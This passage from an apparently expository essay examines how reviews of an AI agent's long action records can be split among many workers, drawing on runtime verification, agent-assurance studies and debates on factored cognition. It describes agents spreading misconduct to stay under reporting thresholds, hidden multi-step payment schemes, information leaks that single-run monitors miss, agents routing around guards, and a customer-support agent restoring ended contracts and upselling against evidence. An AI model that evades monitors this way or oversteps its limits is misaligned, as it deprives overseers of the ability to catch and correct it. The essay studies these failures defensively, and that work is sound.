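4. Can someone supply a certificate? The agent might state its condition at every boundary between pieces, or an opponent might point to the two statements that clash.
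5. Can the evaluated party choose how to spread its conduct over the pieces? An agent that knows where the cuts fall, or how bad something has to look before a worker reports it, can keep every piece below that level.

The fifth question doesn't matter when workers report exact totals, because payments add up to the same sum however the agent spreads them. It matters when workers decide what is worth reporting. Splitting the record at random gives little protection. If the company shuffled its million actions into 1,000 equal groups, two particular actions would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the same group.

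### Answers for the back-office agent

For all five of the company's questions, 1,000 workers each read one piece. They can fill in all the summaries in the same reading.

| Question | Summary of one piece | Merge | Work after the first reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many violations? | a count, 10 bits | addition | 999 additions, plus a second look at flagged actions |
| Which was the worst? | a severity score and the action's position, 24 bits | keep the higher score | 999 comparisons |
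| Over $50,000? | a total in cents, about 32 bits | addition | 999 additions and one comparison |
| Any contradictions? | a list of about 200 claims | sort by customer | about 10,000 checks, one per customer |
| A hidden plan? | a short map for each known type of plan | composition | 999 compositions per type, with no guarantee for other plans |

Adding up the workers' counts of violations introduces no error, so the accuracy of the total depends on the workers. If the agent broke a rule 100 times in a million actions and workers wrongly flag one harmless action in 1,000, the total comes to about 1,100 even if they catch every violation. Workers should also report the positions of the actions they flag so that those actions can be rechecked. Rechecking 1,100 actions takes about three hours at ten seconds each.

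Finding the worst violation by severity score requires 1,000 workers to use the scale in the same way, which is hard to ensure. The company could instead take the worst action from each piece and have a judge compare them two at a time. This comparison is associative only if the judge's preferences are consistent. A judge might rank a privacy breach as worse than an overpayment, the overpayment as worse than a false statement, and the false statement as worse than the privacy breach. The action judged worst overall would then depend on which two the judge compared first.

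The spending total is exact, but refunds could bring it back under the limit after the agent has gone over. To catch this, each worker reports the total $t$ for its piece and the highest running total $h$ within it. Two neighbouring pieces merge into one with total $t_1 + t_2$ and highest running total $\max(h_1, t_1 + h_2)$. The bank's statement provides a separate check, since the agent didn't write it.

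Summaries used to find contradictions have to grow with the record. If each piece contains 200 claims, the full table has 200,000. With 10,000 customers, that averages 20 claims per customer, which one worker can easily check together. About 10,000 short checks then replace the 500,500 needed to check every pair of pieces and every piece by itself. These short checks also catch contradictions among three or more claims about the same customer, but they miss those between claims about different customers, such as promising the last item in stock to two people. To catch those, the company would need a second table sorted by product.

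The last question has only a partial answer, because the company can list the types of plan it knows about but not those nobody has thought of. One known type is adding a supplier, approving it and then paying it without involving anyone else. For a plan with five steps in a fixed order, the state is the number of steps completed so far, from zero to five, so a map has six entries. Fifty such plans need 300 entries. If all the steps must concern the same supplier, workers need separate maps for each supplier, which makes the summary larger still.

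OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* gives the example of a person who divides the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways these attacks might interact. The first two parts can be worked on separately, but whoever takes the third may need facts about servers and routers that the other workers had no reason to report.

### Classifying other tasks

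| Task | Does it split? | Reason | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about the order of actions | yes, exactly, if the rule has few states | a short map from starting state to ending state is enough | turning a policy into precise rules |
| Tracing a claim through several sources | in parallel if the author supplies the chain, otherwise one step at a time | each source reveals which one to open next | sources that the chain leaves out |
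| Checking a formal proof | yes, exactly | each step needs only the statements it cites | whether the theorem means what people intended |
| Reviewing code with written interfaces | yes, for whatever the interfaces cover | each part has to meet its own interface and can rely on the others' | anything the interfaces omit |
| Reviewing code without interfaces | not reliably | any part may depend on any detail of another | faults that involve several parts |
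| Judging whether innocent-looking acts form a plan | only for plans that someone has defined | a definition is needed to work out what a summary must keep | every other plan |
| Judging whether research is original | partly | workers can compare it with separate batches of earlier work | ideas that follow from two earlier papers together |
| Judging the quality of research | nobody knows how | experts can't fully state what their verdict rests on | most of the judgement |

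Rules about order are the best understood case, because engineers have checked them on divided logs for years. *Trace checking of Metric Temporal Logic with Aggregating Modalities using MapReduce* (Bianculli, Ghezzi and Krstić, 2014) describes an algorithm for rules that combine order, timing and counts. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) covers systems that used MapReduce to check rules about order on logs of more than nine million entries. These systems split the rule as well as the log. To check that every payment follows an approval within a day, a first round could find the payments and approvals, a second could match them, and a third could look for unmatched payments. One approach in the survey needs an expert to work out by hand how to split the log.

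Some rules are harder to check while the agent is still running. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, explains that a finite series of events can prove that an agent has broken some rules or satisfied others, but that for some rules it can prove neither. "Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is one of these, because an open complaint may still get an answer and a new one may always arrive. Once the record is finished, workers can determine whether every complaint was answered. Each worker reports which complaints are still open at the end of its piece of the record and which complaints from earlier pieces were answered in it.

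Tracing a claim to its origin takes multiple hops. A report may cite an article, which cites a study, which cites a data set. A reviewer has to read each source to find the next, unless the author supplies the relevant passage from each one. Then different workers can check all the links at once, and their verdicts can be merged with an AND, so the chain passes only if every link does. Small changes in meaning can still add up from link to link, as losses do when text is merged repeatedly. A complete chain also doesn't rule out other sources that disagree.

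A formal proof is a list of steps that each follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so it can be verified without any other evidence. A worker who checks a step needs to see the statements it cites, but not their proofs. Dishonest authors gain nothing by choosing where to put a mistake, because workers check every step.

Programmers can give code a similar structure by writing interfaces, which specify what each part of a program needs and what it must do. A program with 100 parts then needs 100 reviews, each covering one part and the interfaces of the parts it uses. Without interfaces, checking every pair takes 4,950 reviews and can still miss a fault that involves three parts. Interfaces help only with the behavior they specify. If an interface requires a part to check passwords but doesn't forbid storing them, a part that stores and leaks passwords can pass review.

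To test whether a paper is original, the company can write a one-page description of the paper's contribution and ask each worker to compare it with a batch of earlier papers. The company then merges the answers with an OR, so the paper counts as unoriginal if any worker finds a match. This works if the description is fair and the idea, when it isn't new, appears in a single earlier paper.

### What each kind of checker can decide

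*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) sorts methods for checking agents by the kind of requirement each can decide. A method can give the right verdict on every record only if records it can't tell apart always need the same verdict. This is the interchangeability test applied to what a checker sees instead of what a worker reports.

Huang applied five methods, one after another, to 456 recorded conversations in which a Claude model from early 2025 worked in customer support for a telephone company. The last column shows how many of the runs at least one method had flagged so far:

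| Method | What it reads | What it can't see | Runs flagged so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | the final state | how the agent got there | 231 |
| Rule checker | the finished record | unlisted rules and the agent's reasons | 391 |
| Support checker | what the agent had seen when it acted | whether a well-supported action is right | 401 |
| Early-warning model | the record so far | failures missing from its training labels | 407 |
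| Gate | one proposed action and its context | duties to act | 407 |

In one run that passed the outcome check, the agent read that a phone line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. The rule checker caught this. In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had used only 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer so, and then sold them more data. The sale broke none of the listed rules, but the support checker caught it because the usage figure the agent had read contradicted the only reason for the sale. An early-warning model trained on outcomes detected none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a line after its contract had ended.

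The rule checker's work is the easiest to split. For the rule about ended contracts, each worker reports three facts about each phone line: whether its piece shows that the contract has ended, whether the agent restored the line, and whether it did so after seeing that the contract had ended. The merger finds a violation if either piece contains one, or if the earlier piece shows the ended contract and the later one shows the restoration. The support checker's work is harder to split because a later message can correct any earlier fact, so a summary has to keep every fact that a future action might depend on.

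Huang used simplified versions of the methods and 20 rules from one company's policy, so the counts are weak evidence of how often agents fail in general. Huang also warns that the 49 unflagged runs are not evidence of compliance, because they may break rules that nobody has written down. Someone may also have misled an agent by showing it only selected true facts. Checking each fact would not catch this, because the failure comes from what the agent never saw.

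Even known rules can be hard to write precisely, and a company that writes a rule wrongly will check the wrong thing even if it merges the results perfectly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

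Some requirements can't be checked from a single run. Suppose an assistant may tell outsiders when a manager is free, but not why she is busy. It offers one time slot when she has an ordinary meeting and a different slot when she has a confidential interview, so its choice depends on the secret. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, prove that a monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any such leak. Each run is acceptable by itself, so flagging it would be a false alarm. An evaluator who read the whole run would have the same problem, so splitting the record isn't the cause. According to *The Oversight Gap* (2026), Stein and colleagues found misconduct spread over several runs by pooling evidence from 10 to 600 runs.

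### Judgement that rests on intuition

The quality of research is hard to judge in pieces because experts often can't say what they based their verdict on. One critic of factored cognition compares a person's understanding to a meeting where most people stay quiet until something they know about comes up. A worker who hands in a report and leaves can't speak up later, so they have to decide what matters before they know what the rest of the record contains.

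Another sceptic, in a series of posts, tries to define how separable a subproblem is by the length of its solution, counting only what the rest of the work needs. Someone who thinks about a chess position for an hour has many ideas that are hard to write down briefly, but the answer to "is this bishop move any good?" may be a single word. This test is close to asking whether a small summary exists. A reader objected that long answers can be fine if they are easy to combine, as when a program works out two long strings separately and then compares them symbol by symbol. The company's tables of claims are another example of long answers that are easy to combine.

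The series ends with a stronger argument, which is that people working on a hard problem alternate between asking subquestions and answering them, and each answer helps them ask a better question. If every answer increased a person's understanding by a tenth, ten questions would multiply it by 2.6 and 100 questions by almost 14,000. A worker with time for only a few questions never reaches the best ones. Asking a copy "what should I ask?" doesn't help much if finding the right question is most of the work.

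For this reason, the sceptic gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show people solving the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook in pieces of 30 minutes each. But the sceptic also gave an 80% chance that debate would not fail for fundamental reasons, because debaters who already understand a problem can choose how to divide it. One proof in the series concerns operators on a seven-dimensional space, yet one of its steps is only

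$$\lambda^2 + \lambda + 1 = \left(\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}$$

A judge can check this with school algebra, without knowing what an operator is.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano grants that some abilities can't be broken into pieces. Wei Dai's example is a translator who learned French from many sample translations and may be able to use that knowledge only by translating whole sentences. Christiano proposes splitting the task anyway and accepting a worse translation, because a simple question leaves less room for an argument that could manipulate the worker. The system might then know no French and have to consult a dictionary, but he hopes it could still learn what it needs from outside sources, including human experts.

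Wei Dai replied in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that splitting would also damage the system's understanding of what people want, because that understanding depends on knowledge people can't inspect in themselves. Workers would take requests too literally without noticing. Relying on outside experts doesn't avoid the dilemma, because the experts could also be manipulated through large questions, and small questions wouldn't draw on much of what the experts know. Christiano awarded the post $5,000 in a contest for likely problems with his approach (*Prize for probable problems*).

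One reply to Wei Dai argues that amplification mainly has to prevent an AI from working against its user, rather than from misunderstanding the user. This is a reasonable defence of amplification as a method for training assistants, but it is less help with a review, because a reviewer who misunderstands the record may give the wrong verdict even with good intentions.

Checking a result often takes less intuition than discovering it. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu doubts that explicit verbal steps could reproduce the intuition of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for sudden insights. But he thinks such steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, since other mathematicians have verified most of them. One commenter thinks people exaggerate how sudden these insights were. Ramanujan famously told a visitor that 1729 is the smallest number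 that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways, but he had apparently written this in a notebook years earlier.

Mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step, but researchers have no similar rules for deciding whether a paper is important. A paper is usually short enough for one person to read, though, so the company can have workers check the citations, calculations and code, then give their reports to an expert who reads the whole paper.

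### Unknown structure and redesigned work

Nobody knows how to split the search for an arbitrary hidden plan, or the judgement of research quality, without losing the answer. This doesn't prove that it can't be done. Even a proof would rule out only one kind of splitting. For example, the bound on contradictions rules out using short summaries but not checking pairs.

Without a proof that a reporting format preserves the answer, a company can test the format on records short enough for one person to read. It could find pieces of two different records that got the same summary, swap them, and ask careful evaluators to judge the original and swapped records. If a swap changes a verdict, the summary left out something important. If many swaps change nothing, the format is probably good enough for ordinary records, though an agent might still construct a record that defeats it.

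It may be easier to redesign the agent's work than to find a better way of reviewing it. Pandey and colleagues tested an agent that could share a limited amount of calendar information. It exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 of 60 when a guard checked each action against the agent's stated purpose. A guard that kept a running total reduced this to zero and blocked none of the harmless control runs. For the assistant that leaks why a manager is busy, they suggest composing each message from the free and busy times alone, so that the assistant doesn't have the reason and can't reveal it.

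*ETAS* (2026) describes a programming language for agent systems that applies a similar idea to rules about order. Programs declare their possible effects, and a checker tests a summary of the possible request sequences against the rule. A monitor checks the rest while the program runs. In Huang's records, a gate would have refused all 30 attempts to restore a line after its contract had ended. But a gate can only refuse actions, so it couldn't make the agent run a required test after a repair.

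Redesigning a task can change its class, because the theorems depend on what information is available and exactly what the company asks. If the agent has to declare its state or use a fixed list of suppliers, the company can replace a vague question with a precise one, but the answer may still leave out what the company cares about. For example, an agent could follow every procedure for paying approved suppliers and still favour one of them for a bad reason.

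Restrictions can also make an agent less useful. In a study described by Dantas and colleagues, a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions, but the agents often found other ways to act unsafely. In most settings, they finished fewer than one task in 20 correctly and without breaking a safety rule. This is only one study, and other agents may do better, but it suggests that a company should check whether its agent can still do the job under the new rules, as well as whether the rules make the job easier to review.
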